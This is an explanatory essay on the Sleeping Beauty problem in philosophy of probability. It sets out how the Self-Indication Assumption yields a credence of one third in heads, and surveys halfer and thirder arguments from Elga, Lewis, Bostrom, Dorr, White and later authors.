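# The Self-Indication Assumption and the One-Third Answer to Sleeping Beauty

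## Sleeping Beauty, SIA and how SIA gives one third

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman wakes in the middle of an experiment, cannot tell what day it is, and has to decide how strongly to believe that a coin landed heads. Most philosophers who give a number answer either 1/2 or 1/3. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is a general rule for reasoning from the fact that one exists, or is awake. It favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in one's own situation they contain. Applied to Sleeping Beauty, SIA gives 1/3. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone who answers 1/3 must therefore accept SIA, because in other cases it has consequences that many of them find hard to believe.

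The philosopher Adam Elga's *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) set out the version of the problem from which most of the later literature starts. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days. During that time they wake her briefly, once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she first wakes, what should her credence in heads be (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1)? Robert Stalnaker named the problem, having learnt of similar cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. The game theorists Piccione and Rubinstein had already published a version in 1997, in which they gave a case for each of two answers without choosing between them. Elga notes that the puzzle doesn't depend on the drug, only on Beauty believing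 that the set-up is as described.

Elga introduces both answers with the words "of course!", and each does look obvious by itself. Before the experiment, Beauty was certain that the coin was fair, so her credence in heads was 1/2. She also knew that she would wake at least once whatever happened, so she seems to learn nothing by waking and has no reason to change her credence. The argument for 1/3 is based on repeating the experiment. In a hundred trials, the coin will land heads about fifty times, with one waking each, and tails about fifty times, with two wakings each. Only about a third of the wakings follow heads, so 1/3 seems right on any particular waking. But Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that the same series supports 1/2 if one counts the trials in which Beauty is right instead of the wakings on which she is right.

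To be more exact, suppose that the first waking falls on Monday and the second, if there is one, on Tuesday. Beauty can then be sure on waking that she is in one of three predicaments:

- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

The remaining combination, heads and Tuesday (H2), is a day she sleeps through.

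H1 and T1 differ in how the coin fell, which is a fact about the world. T1 and T2 belong to the same course of events and differ only in where Beauty now is in it. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world as a whole is like. Beauty could know the world's whole history, including that the coin landed tails, and still not know whether today is Monday.

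Beauty's uncertainty is about times within a single life, so a unit smaller than a person is useful. Bostrom (2002), in *Observation Selection Theory*, a chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*, uses "observer-moment" for a brief time-segment of an observer. Each of Beauty's wakings counts as one. The exact length of the segments does not matter as long as it is the same for all of them, because the calculation uses only their relative numbers.

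### SSA and SIA

Bostrom prefers to start from a different rule, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA). Someone who follows SSA reasons, within each hypothesis, as if they were a random member of their reference class, the set of observers or observer-moments from which the rule treats them as drawn. If nine-tenths of the people in the class are in blue cells, each of them should have credence 9/10 in being in a blue cell until they learn more, even if no lottery assigned the cells. Bostrom (2002) explains in *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument* that SSA only fixes certain conditional probabilities, and that the talk of random sampling is a way of remembering which ones. SSA gives a hypothesis no extra probability for containing more members of the class.

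SIA does favor hypotheses that contain more observers in your situation. Armstrong formulates it as reasoning as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who, for all you know, might exist. LessWrong's wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption* stresses that the draw is weighted by each possible observer's probability of existing. So if two hypotheses start out equally likely and one contains twice as many observers in your situation, SIA makes that one twice as probable as the other. A few extra observers are not enough to make an unlikely hypothesis the more probable one.

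The meaning of "SIA" has shifted. Bostrom used it for the bonus alone, which could be added to SSA, and called the combination SSA+SIA. Armstrong uses "SIA" for the combination and describes this as the more common usage.

SIA came out of the debate over the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place among all the humans who may ever live that humanity is likelier to die out soon than we would otherwise think. In 1992 Dennis Dieks replied with something like SIA, though in Bostrom's judgement not very transparently. More people exist if humanity lasts a long time, so under SIA one's own existence favours that hypothesis. This shift offsets the doomsday shift, and in 1994 Kopf, Krtouš and Page showed that the two shifts cancel exactly. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the objection independently in a 1999 paper. Bostrom named the assumption, as Olum notes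 in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), but rejected it. Olum defends it and writes it as a formula in which the probability of a hypothesis, given that I exist, is proportional to its prior probability times the number of observers it contains.

### The calculation

For Beauty the formula needs one adjustment. What has to be counted is not observers in general but observer-moments that match hers, meaning those she could not tell apart from her present one:

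posterior probability ∝ prior probability × number of matching observer-moments

The prior is the probability a hypothesis had before Beauty took account of being awake, here 1/2 for each side of the coin.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Matching observer-moments | Prior × number | Credence on waking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/2 | 1 (H1) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tails | 1/2 | 2 (T1, T2) | 1 | 2/3 |

The products add up to 3/2, and dividing each of them by 3/2 gives the last column. Beauty cannot tell T1 from T2, so she splits the 2/3 for tails equally between them and has credence 1/3 in each of H1, T1 and T2. Before the experiment begins, 3/2 is also the number of wakings she should expect. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (Barlow, 2025) generalizes this to any finite arrangement of wakings. On the thirder's weighting, the credence in a claim about the world is the expected number of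 wakings in outcomes where the claim is true, divided by the expected number of wakings overall. For heads, that is 1/2 divided by 3/2, or 1/3.

The coin remains fair, with a 1/2 chance of landing heads. The 1/3 is a credence about one toss, held by someone who is awake in the experiment and does not know what day it is.

If someone tells Beauty it is Monday, she can rule out T2. Her credences in H1 and T1 were equal before and remain equal, so her credence in heads returns to 1/2. Applying the rule afresh gives the same result, since each side of the coin now has one waking that matches what she knows. If she learnt instead that it was Tuesday, her credence in heads would drop to 0. Her credence of 1/3 before hearing anything is the average of those two values, weighted by how likely each day is: 2/3 × 1/2 for Monday plus 1/3 × 0 for Tuesday.

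If tails brings any number N of wakings and heads still brings one, the products are N/2 for tails and 1/2 for heads, so Beauty's credence in heads is 1/(N + 1). With nine tails wakings it is 1/10. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, considers a case in which tails means a million further wakings after Monday. N is then 1,000,001, and on waking Beauty should give heads a credence of 1/1,000,002. Bostrom finds that much confidence about the toss of a fair coin excessive. But it agrees with the count of wakings that made 1/3 attractive, since over many runs there would be about 1,000,001 tails wakings for every heads waking. Anyone who accepts this frequency argument in the original case needs a reason to reject it here.

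SSA gives a different answer. Suppose the reference class contains only Beauty's wakings in the experiment. It then has one member, H1, if the coin landed heads, and two, T1 and T2, if it landed tails. Either way, every member has exactly the evidence that Beauty has, so finding herself with that evidence does not favour heads or tails. Her credence in heads stays at 1/2, and she divides the other half equally between T1 and T2, giving each 1/4. This makes her a halfer, someone whose credence in heads on waking is 1/2, whereas SIA makes her a thirder.

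If a halfer Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out T2. H1 then has twice the credence of T1, and her credence in heads rises, oddly, to 2/3. David Lewis, the best-known halfer, accepted this consequence, and the position is called Lewisian after him. Double halfers reject it and keep their credence in heads at 1/2 even after learning that it is Monday, so they cannot update by conditional probability in the ordinary way.

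The SSA result also depends on who is in the reference class. Bostrom (2002), in *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, works through a version in which Beauty has one conscious moment on Sunday, one on waking on Monday, one on Monday afternoon after the researchers have told her the day, and, if the coin landed tails, one more on waking on Tuesday. If the class includes all of these, she wakes without knowing the day in one moment out of three on heads and two out of four on tails. Waking without knowing the day therefore slightly favours tails, and the probability of heads is 2/5. Adding equal numbers of outsiders (observer-moments other than Beauty's wakings in the experiment) under heads and tails lowers this probability further, and it approaches 1/3 as they become very numerous.

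SIA removes this dependence, provided that the class is wide enough to include every moment that matches one's own. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the algebra. With Bostrom's numbers, the bonus multiplies heads by 3, the size of its class, and SSA then multiplies it by 1/3, the fraction of the class that matches. For tails the factors are 4 and 2/4. The products are 1 for heads and 2 for tails, the number of matching moments in each case. The size of the class cancels because the bonus multiplies by it and SSA divides by it. This is an advantage over SSA, whose defenders have to say which class is right and why, but it does not show that the bonus is justified.

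### Counting persons and counting moments

SIA gives 1/3 only if one counts observer-moments rather than persons. Beauty is one person whether the coin lands heads or tails, so counting persons makes both products 1/2 × 1 and leaves heads at 1/2. This is easy to miss because the usual statements of SIA, including Olum's formula, refer to observers. Read strictly, they give Beauty no reason to move from 1/2. When Bostrom compares the two lines of reasoning in 2007, he states SIA for observers and the 1/3 view for "agent-parts", which are the same as observer-moments.

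In most situations it would hardly matter whether we count persons or moments. A person who lives through Monday and then Tuesday has different memories on the two days, so the Tuesday moments do not match the Monday ones, and a longer life adds nothing to the count of matching moments. The forgetting drug makes the two counts differ because it makes two moments of one life match. The counts agree again in the incubator, a variant Armstrong describes alongside the original. No Beauty exists beforehand, and a machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two, in separate but identical rooms, if it lands tails. The ratio of heads to tails is then 1 to 2 for both persons and moments, so either way of counting gives heads a probability of 1/3.

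So one could consistently apply SIA only to persons, answering 1/3 in the incubator and 1/2 for Beauty. Kierland and Monton argued in 2005 that duplicating a person is fundamentally different from duplicating one person's wakings, and Bostrom expects that they would choose the opposite combination, keeping 1/3 for Beauty while rejecting SIA across persons. Moments seem the better unit for Beauty, because she knows who she is and is asking which of her wakings this is.

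### How opinion divides

Barlow sorts the literature into Lewisian halfers, double halfers, thirders, and those who consider the question ambiguous or badly posed. The dispute continues. In *Sleeping Beauty*, Ackermans (2024) offers a new argument for 1/3 that is meant to end the halfer position. Barlow also reports a suggestion by the mathematician Peter Winkler that most philosophers are thirders and that publication bias hides this.

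*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, partly supports that suggestion. It polled 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, though not every respondent saw every question. About 430 answered the question on Sleeping Beauty, excluding those who felt insufficiently familiar with it. Of these, 27.7% accepted or leaned towards 1/3, 18.6% favoured 1/2, and 53.4% gave some other response. Thirders outnumbered halfers but were well short of a majority. The survey asked only for Beauty's credence, not the reasoning behind it, so these figures don't measure support for SIA. Elga, for example, argues for 1/3 without mentioning SIA.

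## Arguments for one third that do not assume SIA

Elga reaches 1/3 without giving extra probability to hypotheses on which there are more observers. He considers Beauty's three predicaments two at a time and asks what she should believe if she were told a little more.

Suppose Beauty learns that the coin landed tails. She must then be in T1 or T2. The two feel alike to her and belong to the same possible world, so no fact about the world could favour one over the other. Elga argues that even a very restricted principle of indifference then requires her to give them equal credence. Her credences on learning tails should match her prior credences conditional on tails, so P(T1) = P(T2) even before she learns how the coin landed.

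Now suppose someone tells her instead that it is Monday, which leaves H1 and T1. The researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they can toss it before or after that waking, and Elga holds that her credence should be the same either way. Suppose they toss it afterwards and Beauty knows this. Her credence in H1 is then her credence that a future toss of a fair coin will land heads, which should be 1/2. So P(H1 | Monday) = 1/2, which means P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are equal and they sum to 1, so each is 1/3.

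Elga agrees with halfers that Beauty gets no new information on waking, if information means evidence that rules out some possible world. He thinks her credence changes because her place in time has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday her credence in heads didn't depend on whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, but when she wakes it does depend on whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Elga accepts a surprising consequence of this view. On Sunday Beauty should have credence 1/2 in heads, even though she is certain that on Monday her credence will be 1/3, without her having received new information or suffered a cognitive lapse. This violates the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which would require her to adopt the later credence on Sunday.

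### Lewis's reply

In his 2001 reply to Elga, Lewis accepted that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence and that the timing of the toss is irrelevant. But he held that only new, relevant evidence should change a credence, and that waking gives Beauty none. On his view, her credence in heads stays at 1/2 when she wakes and rises to 2/3 only when she learns that it is Monday.

Lewis's position is stronger than the figure of 2/3 makes it look. Unlike Elga, he never has to say that a perfectly rational person changed her mind about a coin without learning anything relevant to it. On his account, Beauty's credence in heads rises to 2/3 because hearing that it is Monday tells her something about the future, that she is not now in it. He counts that as evidence about a toss whose result matters only on Tuesday.

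If Beauty gives equal credence to T1 (tails and Monday) and T2 (tails and Tuesday) and updates by conditional probability, her credence in heads cannot be 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. Elga argues that it is 1/2 after she learns this and derives 1/3 for her credence before, while Lewis argues that it is 1/2 before and derives 2/3 for her credence after.

The Principal Principle, which Lewis himself formulated, seems to support Elga's choice. It requires, roughly, that your credences match what you take the objective chances to be, and the chance that a fair coin will land heads is 1/2. But the principle does not apply to someone with "inadmissible" information, such as an oracle's report of how the coin will fall. Bostrom points out that Beauty's self-locating information may be inadmissible too. On Lewis's theory, chances summarise patterns of facts in the world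 but not where in it anyone is, so knowing them need not settle everything relevant to a future event. Our intuitions about what is admissible here are no firmer than our intuitions about the answer. Bostrom concludes that the coin-toss step rests on a bare appeal to intuition.

Elga's premise is still a strong intuition. Neal calls the move to 2/3 ridiculous, because a Beauty who knows it is Monday is in the same position as anyone else who has slept well and is asked to predict a fair toss. Bostrom, who rejects both answers, also finds a gap in Lewis's account. Suppose the researchers toss the coin just before the Monday waking. If "I am not yet in the later period" can be evidence about the coin, then "I am now in the period after the toss" should also be able to count as evidence when Beauty wakes. Lewis gives no reason for treating them differently. These objections don't prove Elga's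 premise, but Lewis still needs to explain why "it is Monday" bears on the coin and "I am awake today" does not.

### Striking out a fourth possibility

Several thirders have tried to show that "I am awake today" does bear on how the coin landed. In 2002 Cian Dorr proposed a variant of the problem, which *Sleeping Beauty: a note on Dorr's argument for 1/3* (Bradley 2003) restates before criticising his argument. Beauty now wakes on both days, however the coin lands. After tails, the researchers give her the usual drug on Monday night. After heads, they give her a weaker one, which only delays her memories of Monday. Her first minute awake on Tuesday is the same as it would have been with the stronger drug, but then the memories return.

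During the first minute, Beauty has four possibilities to consider, H1, H2, T1 and T2, and no reason to favor any of them, so each gets 1/4. If the minute passes and no memories return, H2 is ruled out. The other three remain equally likely, so each rises to 1/3. Dorr argued that Beauty is then in the same position as in the original problem, and that a minute's delay cannot justify a credence in heads of 1/3 in one case and 1/2 in the other.

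Bradley accepts every number in the variant but rejects the comparison with the original case. In the variant, Beauty could have found out that H2 was true. A flood of memories would have raised her credence in heads to 1, so its absence must lower it. In the original case, she sleeps through H2 and could never have learnt that she was in it, so waking without those memories gives her no evidence against heads. This objection applies to Elga's version of the problem. White (2006) notes in *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* that in Dorr's own version of the original, Beauty wakes on Tuesday after heads too, with her memories intact.

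Russell (2020), in *Sleeping Beauty's Evidence*, argues that one can have evidence against a claim even if one could not have learnt evidence for it. Suppose I want to know whether I am popular but could not bear to hear that I am not. I ask a friend who knows to wake me tonight only if I am. If I find myself awake, I have evidence that I am popular, though I could not have found myself asleep. Probability theory requires that some proposition would have counted the other way (here, that I am asleep), but not that I could have learnt it.

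Russell's example answers only part of Bradley's objection. In that example, my being woken at all is news about the world, whereas Beauty was certain to wake at least once. She learns that she is awake *today*, and Bradley also objects that she has only such self-locating information to go on. Russell replies that we should ask what her evidence supports now, however she got it. She can tell that she woke today, that today is Monday or Tuesday, that the coin was fair, and that she does not wake on Tuesday after heads. Without the last item, the four combinations of coin result and day get 1/4 each. Adding it rules out heads and Tuesday (H2) and leaves the other three with 1/3 each. A halfer then has to find further evidence that brings heads back up to 1/2. Russell does not rule this out, and says that it depends on disputed questions about what counts as evidence.

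Neal also argues for one third by giving Beauty a companion. A Prince sleeps in the same room and wakes on both days, and a drug makes him forget Monday. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake too, he should give heads 1/3, since the chance of seeing this was 1/2 on heads and 1 on tails. Beauty can talk to him and has all the information he has, so it is hard to see why her credence should differ from his. A follower of Bradley can still say that the Prince, unlike Beauty, might have seen her asleep, but must then hold that two people can share everything they know and still rationally disagree about how a coin landed.

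### A Beauty who dreams

*A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (Ackermans 2026) restores the fourth possibility, heads and Tuesday, without ever letting Beauty learn that it is true. Early on both mornings, before any waking that day, Beauty has a lucid dream in which she can reason. She knows in the dream that it is Monday or Tuesday, but not which.

By Lewis's own principle, Beauty's dreaming credence in heads is 1/2, because she has learnt nothing relevant since Sunday. Some of that 1/2 belongs to H2 (heads and Tuesday), since for all she knows it is Tuesday and the researchers are about to let her sleep on. Call the part that belongs to H1 (heads and Monday) *x*, which must be less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out H2, and her credence in heads becomes *x*/(*x* + 1/2), which is also less than 1/2. Lewis's position therefore fails even without the assumption that Monday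 and Tuesday are equally likely. If they are equally likely, and the day is independent of the coin, *x* is 1/4 and the formula gives 1/3.

A halfer might say that conditional probability does not apply when one of the alternatives is something Beauty could never learn. Ackermans replies with a case in which you have no idea which day of June it is. Someone tosses a coin, and if it lands heads and the date is not 1 June, you will die in five seconds. Five seconds later you are alive. By conditional probability, your credence in tails should now be 30/31. The rule that would defend Lewis's view instead moves all the credence you had in the fatal heads cases to "heads, and it is 1 June". This leaves your credence in heads at 1/2, which seems absurd.

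The halfer's other possible reply is that Beauty does not dream in the original problem. But remembering a dream she was going to have anyway gives her no evidence about the coin, so anyone who thinks credence should depend only on evidence must give the same answer with or without the dream. The argument does not work against double halfers, who already reject ordinary updating.

Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, grants that Beauty's evidence on waking supports 1/3, but he does not think credence should depend only on evidence. Because she is about to lose information, she cannot follow the ideal rules of updating, so he asks which policy, adopted on Sunday, would make her later beliefs most accurate on average. After tails, the policy produces the same beliefs on both wakings. If Beauty adds up their accuracy across the two wakings, H1, T1 and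 T2 carry equal weight and the best credence in heads is 1/3. If she averages it instead, as Schwarz prefers, H1 has weight 1/2 and T1 and T2 have 1/4 each, so the best credence is 1/2.

Ackermans found that this result depends on when the researchers erase Beauty's memory. Schwarz averages over all the occasions on which Beauty updates directly from her Sunday beliefs. If she wakes on Wednesday having forgotten everything since Sunday, Wednesday is one of those occasions and receives part of the weight in the average.

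| Whose version | When they erase her memory | Weight of H1 | Weight of T1 and T2 together | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, only after tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, either way | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/7 |

Beauty always knows when it is Wednesday, so what she will remember then should not affect what she believes on Monday. Ackermans also describes a case with a million tails wakings, where someone tells Beauty the date at once on all but two of them. When she wakes without knowing the day, Schwarz's rule then gives her a credence of about 0.999998 in heads.

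Averaging only over wakings that Beauty cannot tell apart repairs the rule and gives 1/2 in all three versions. Ackermans thinks this is the best defence Lewisian halfers have. But if Beauty also cares about how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday, her best credence in heads falls to about 0.42 on one standard measure of accuracy. Ackermans concedes that the dreaming argument also has a limit. In Schwarz's version, Beauty still remembers Monday when she dreams on Tuesday after heads. So if she dreams without memories of Monday, she can rule out H2 before waking, and she learns nothing more when she wakes.

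### White's challenge and the weather

The most serious challenge to thirders comes from White, who makes the wakings uncertain. Wherever the original story has the researchers wake Beauty, they now switch on a device that succeeds with chance *c*. If *c* is less than 1, she may sleep through the whole experiment, so waking tells her something that even a halfer must count as news: she wakes at least once. The chance of that is *c* after heads and 1 − (1 − *c*)², or 2*c* − *c*², after tails. Conditioning on it gives

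P(heads | I wake at least once) = *c* / (*c* + 2*c* − *c*²) = 1/(3 − *c*)

With *c* = 1 this is 1/2, as halfers say. With *c* = 1/2 it is 2/5, and as *c* shrinks towards 0 it approaches 1/3.

Elga's steps, by contrast, work unchanged for every *c*. T1 and T2 are still equally likely, and an untossed coin still has a 1/2 chance of heads, so the answer is still 1/3. Dorr's steps also give 1/3 for every *c*. White thinks this must be wrong, because how strongly a waking favours tails plainly depends on how likely a waking was, so Beauty's credence should vary with *c*. In one of his examples, *c* is 0.1, and the device runs once after heads but on twenty-five days after tails. The chance that she wakes at all is then 0.1 on heads and about 0.93 on tails, whereas with *c* = 1 it is 1 on both. Thirders give her the same credence in heads whether *c* is 0.1 or 1.

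Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, replies that White has left out part of Beauty's evidence. She learns that she wakes today, which is more specific than learning that she wakes at least once. Each of the four possibilities starts with probability 1/4, which is then multiplied by the chance of waking today. This gives *c*/4 for H1, T1 and T2, and 0 for H2. The first three are equal whatever *c* is, so each gets 1/3. Horgan adds that Elga cannot give this reply, since he says that Beauty learns nothing.

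Dorr's *A challenge for halfers* uses White's method to argue against the one-half answer. In its example, Beauty's room has a skylight, and the weather each day is in one of *n* equally likely states, independently of the other day and of the coin. On waking she sees, say, drizzle, and learns that she wakes at least once in drizzle. The probability that she wakes at least once in drizzle is 1/*n* after heads and 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)² after tails, because after tails she wakes on both days. Conditioning on this evidence, as White does, gives heads a probability of *n*/(3*n* − 1), which is White's formula with *c* = 1/*n*.

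| States of the weather (*n*) | Chance of this weather at a waking, heads | Chance at one or more wakings, tails | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 100/299, about 0.334 |

Real wakings differ in far more than a hundred ways, including traffic noise, hunger and the shadows on the ceiling. A halfer who reasons like White must therefore say very nearly 1/3 in any realistic case, and can keep 1/2 only if Beauty is certain that both wakings would be exactly alike. Even that position is awkward. Suppose she wakes with her eyes shut, in a state that would be the same on both days, and knows that she will soon open them. On this view her credence should be 1/2 now, even though she knows it will fall to nearly 1/3 whatever weather she sees. It is unclear why she should wait until she looks before lowering it.

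Dorr does not think the weather should matter. He argues that evidence includes a self-locating part as well as propositions about the world. As *n* grows, the propositions favour tails more strongly and the self-locating evidence favours it less, so the total stays the same. He says the same happens in White's case as *c* falls. This explains how thirders can keep their answer fixed without ignoring White's numbers, but it does not independently prove that 1/3 is correct.

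Neal uses the same arithmetic to argue for 1/3 directly. Under his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you condition only on the fact that someone has exactly your memories and experiences, and ignore the fact that this someone is you. A fly on the wall may crawl up on Monday and down on Tuesday, and Beauty's heart rate will differ too. If the chance of her exact experiences on any one day is some tiny number ε, the chance that they occur at all is ε after heads and almost 2ε after tails, so the probability of heads is almost exactly 1/3. The method gives 1/2 if the two wakings are certain to be identical, which Elga and Lewis both allow but Neal doubts is possible. Even if he is right, his argument for 1/3 depends on incidental details such as the fly's path, and Dorr finds that kind of dependence incredible.

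### What the four-possibility arguments share with SIA

Dorr's weaker drug, Ackermans's dream, Russell's list of evidence and Horgan's update all use the same calculation. Beauty begins with the coin at 1/2 and today equally likely to be either day. She then takes account of being awake, or of being awake without her memories of Monday. Heads puts her in that state on one day out of two and tails on both, so the evidence is twice as probable on tails. If the experiment lasted *D* days and a hypothesis gave her *k* wakings, the probability of being awake today would be *k*/*D*, and

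posterior probability ∝ prior probability × *k*/*D*

*D* is the same for heads and tails, so it cancels, leaving the prior multiplied by the number of wakings, which is the SIA formula for Beauty. White's *c* also cancels, because the expected number of wakings is *c* for heads and 2*c* for tails. Bostrom describes the reasoning behind 1/3 in the same way, with Beauty treating "I am awake now" as evidence for hypotheses in proportion to the number of wakings they imply.

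The calculation needs a day that Beauty sleeps through. In H2, she exists but is unconscious, or at least has not yet woken, and she can sensibly say that she might have been in that situation. In the incubator case, heads creates one person and tails creates two. The corresponding fourth possibility is "heads, and I am the second person", but no second person exists after heads. SIA also gives 1/3 here, but the person in the room cannot reach that answer by ruling out a day on which she might have been asleep.

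## Whether accepting one third commits you to SIA

SIA gives Beauty a credence of 1/3 in heads, but this does not mean that everyone who answers 1/3 must accept SIA. Bostrom argues that Elga's reasoning, at least, leads to something very like it. Unlike the arguments that rule out heads and Tuesday (H2), Elga's two steps do not require a day that Beauty sleeps through, so they still work when someone else has the extra waking.

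In the case that Bostrom calls Beauty and Doppelganger, the researchers never wake Beauty again after Monday. If the coin lands tails, they create another person, who wakes on Tuesday with the same apparent memories and feelings that Beauty had on Monday. Anyone who wakes in this experiment has three possibilities: she is Beauty and the coin will land heads, she is Beauty and it will land tails, or she is Doppelganger and it landed tails. In 2004 Elga extended his indifference principle to different people in the same world, so the two tails possibilities deserve equal credence. If she learnt that she was Beauty, she would know that the coin had not yet been tossed, and she should think heads and tails equally likely. All three credences are therefore equal, and heads gets 1/3. If tails brings N doppelgangers instead of one, heads gets 1/(N + 2).

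Next, Bostrom removes the coin. Elga and Lewis agree that the researchers may toss it before Beauty wakes. In that case the chance of heads is already 0 or 1 when she wakes, so the argument must rely on her prior credence of 1/2 instead. It should then work equally well for any other claim with that prior, such as that the trillionth digit of π is even. If the researchers create N doppelgangers only if the digit is even, Beauty should wake with a credence of 1/(N + 2) that it is odd. This version doesn't involve chance, amnesia or repeated wakings. It relies on a rule that favours hypotheses in proportion to how many people they put in your situation, which is SIA. Bostrom counts this against the 1/3 answer, because the rule would let a philosopher settle questions in cosmology by counting observers.

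Elga's reason for a credence of 1/2 on Monday was that a fair toss was still to come. The case of π involves no future toss, which weakens the step from the coin to the digit. A thirder needs another reason why learning that she is Beauty should return her to her prior credence.

### Where a thirder can stop

Kierland and Monton (2003), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, which appeared in print in 2005, base their distinction between duplicated people and repeated wakings on accuracy. They ask which credence would make Beauty's beliefs least inaccurate. Their measure is the Brier score, the square of the gap between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If her credence in heads is *x*, each waking scores (1 − *x*)² after heads and *x*² after tails. Her expected inaccuracy is then

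- in total: ½(1 − *x*)² + ½ × 2*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1/3;
- on average per waking: ½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1/2.

Schwarz later used the same contrast to defend 1/2. Kierland and Monton consider both goals reasonable as long as all the wakings are Beauty's own, so they accept both answers. Bostrom is therefore not quite right to describe them as arguing for 1/3.

Kierland and Monton switch to 1/2 when the second waking belongs to a duplicate of Beauty. They argue that she has no epistemic reason to make her own beliefs less accurate so that someone else's can be more accurate. She doesn't know which of the two people she is, so her best estimate of her own inaccuracy is the average over both, and on that estimate she should answer 1/2. In support, they consider the hypothesis that the world splits every second into a billion duplicate worlds, to which they give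 a very low but nonzero credence. If duplicates counted as they do in the 1/3 answer, that credence would keep rising until they were almost certain of it. Frank Arntzenius, who answers 1/3 for duplicates, told them that he avoids this by giving the hypothesis a prior of zero. They reply that even God's testimony could then never persuade him of it.

This position lets a thirder resist the doppelganger case, but it makes a belief about a coin depend on whether two wakings belong to the same person. Bostrom points out that the position makes no difference to the case with a million extra wakings, since all of them are Beauty's. One could also imagine a physical theory on which a single person has many more wakings, although this is less realistic than a case about the number of people.

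One could also deny that Beauty should think herself as likely to be Doppelganger as to be Beauty, because Doppelganger's memories of Sunday are false. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examine a rule that gives massively deceived people less prior probability than undeceived people in the same world. The rule is meant to answer the sceptical worry that we may be short-lived brains, produced by random fluctuations and hallucinating everything. In one illustration, they multiply the prior probability of deceived people by 0.1. If Doppelganger counts as massively deceived, heads then gets 1/2.1, or about 0.48. The answer to the original problem is still 1/3, because Beauty's memories of Sunday are genuine on both days. But with a million doppelgangers, the probability of heads would fall to about 1/100,000 even with this discount.

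Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, accepts the move to other people but relies on chance throughout. Thomas's version of the Principal Principle requires credences to match known chances whenever a person's evidence leaves exactly one place where she could be in each possible world. Beauty's evidence on waking does not meet this condition, because tails leaves her two places, T1 and T2. If she learns that it is Monday, H1 and T1 remain, one in each world, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. If she learns instead that either the coin landed heads or it is Tuesday, H1 and T2 remain, and her credence in heads should again be 1/2. So P(H1) = P(T1) and P(H1) = P(T2), and each is 1/3. Thomas thus derives the equality of T1 and T2 from chance alone, without the indifference principle that Elga needed.

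The principle does not apply to the digit of π, since the digit has no chance of being different. Thomas concedes that it does not cover the choice between scientific theories either, but suggests how to extend it. When people call two theories equally likely, they usually know who they are and what time it is. Thomas proposes treating a judgement made with that knowledge like a known chance, and the same counting rule then follows. Beauty's prior for the digit seems to be such a judgement, because she held it on Sunday, knowing that it was Sunday. The extension therefore gives Bostrom's 1/(N + 2). A thirder can reject the extension, but then needs a reason to treat a Sunday credence of 1/2 differently when it does not come from a coin.

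Even without the extension, Thomas accepts much of what critics dislike in SIA. On Thomas's view, when chance determines how many copies of you exist, you should favour outcomes with more copies. Thomas calls this biting the bullet, but adds that the probability of heads in an ordinary coin toss is still 1/2, as long as the expected number of copies does not depend on how the coin lands.

### One third from SSA

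SSA offers a way to reach 1/3, or very nearly 1/3, with no bonus for larger numbers. Suppose the reference class contains Beauty's wakings and M outsiders, and that M is the same for heads and tails. After heads, one of the M + 1 members matches Beauty's present moment. After tails, two of the M + 2 members do. With a prior of 1/2 for each side of the coin,

P(heads) = [1/(M + 1)] / [1/(M + 1) + 2/(M + 2)] = (M + 2)/(3M + 4)

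Learning that it is Monday removes one of the two tails wakings and raises this to (M + 2)/(2M + 3).

| Outsiders (M) | Credence in heads on waking | Credence in heads given Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 4/7, about 0.571 |
| 10 | 6/17, about 0.353 | 12/23, about 0.522 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3336 | about 0.5002 |
| No limit | tends to 1/3 | tends to 1/2 |

Lewis's two answers are in the first row and Elga's are in the last. The 2/5 for M = 2 comes from *Observation Selection Theory Applied*, where the two outsiders are Beauty's other conscious moments.

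Someone who reaches 1/3 in this way rejects Elga's coin-toss step, though only by a tiny margin in a populous world. That margin is enough to block the generalisation to SIA. SSA agrees closely with SIA only while outsiders greatly outnumber doppelgangers. If there are a thousand outsiders, and a million doppelgangers after tails, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/1,000,002, but SSA gives it about 1/1,001. Adding more doppelgangers would hardly lower the SSA figure, because after tails almost every member of the reference class already matches Beauty's situation, and that fraction cannot rise above 1.

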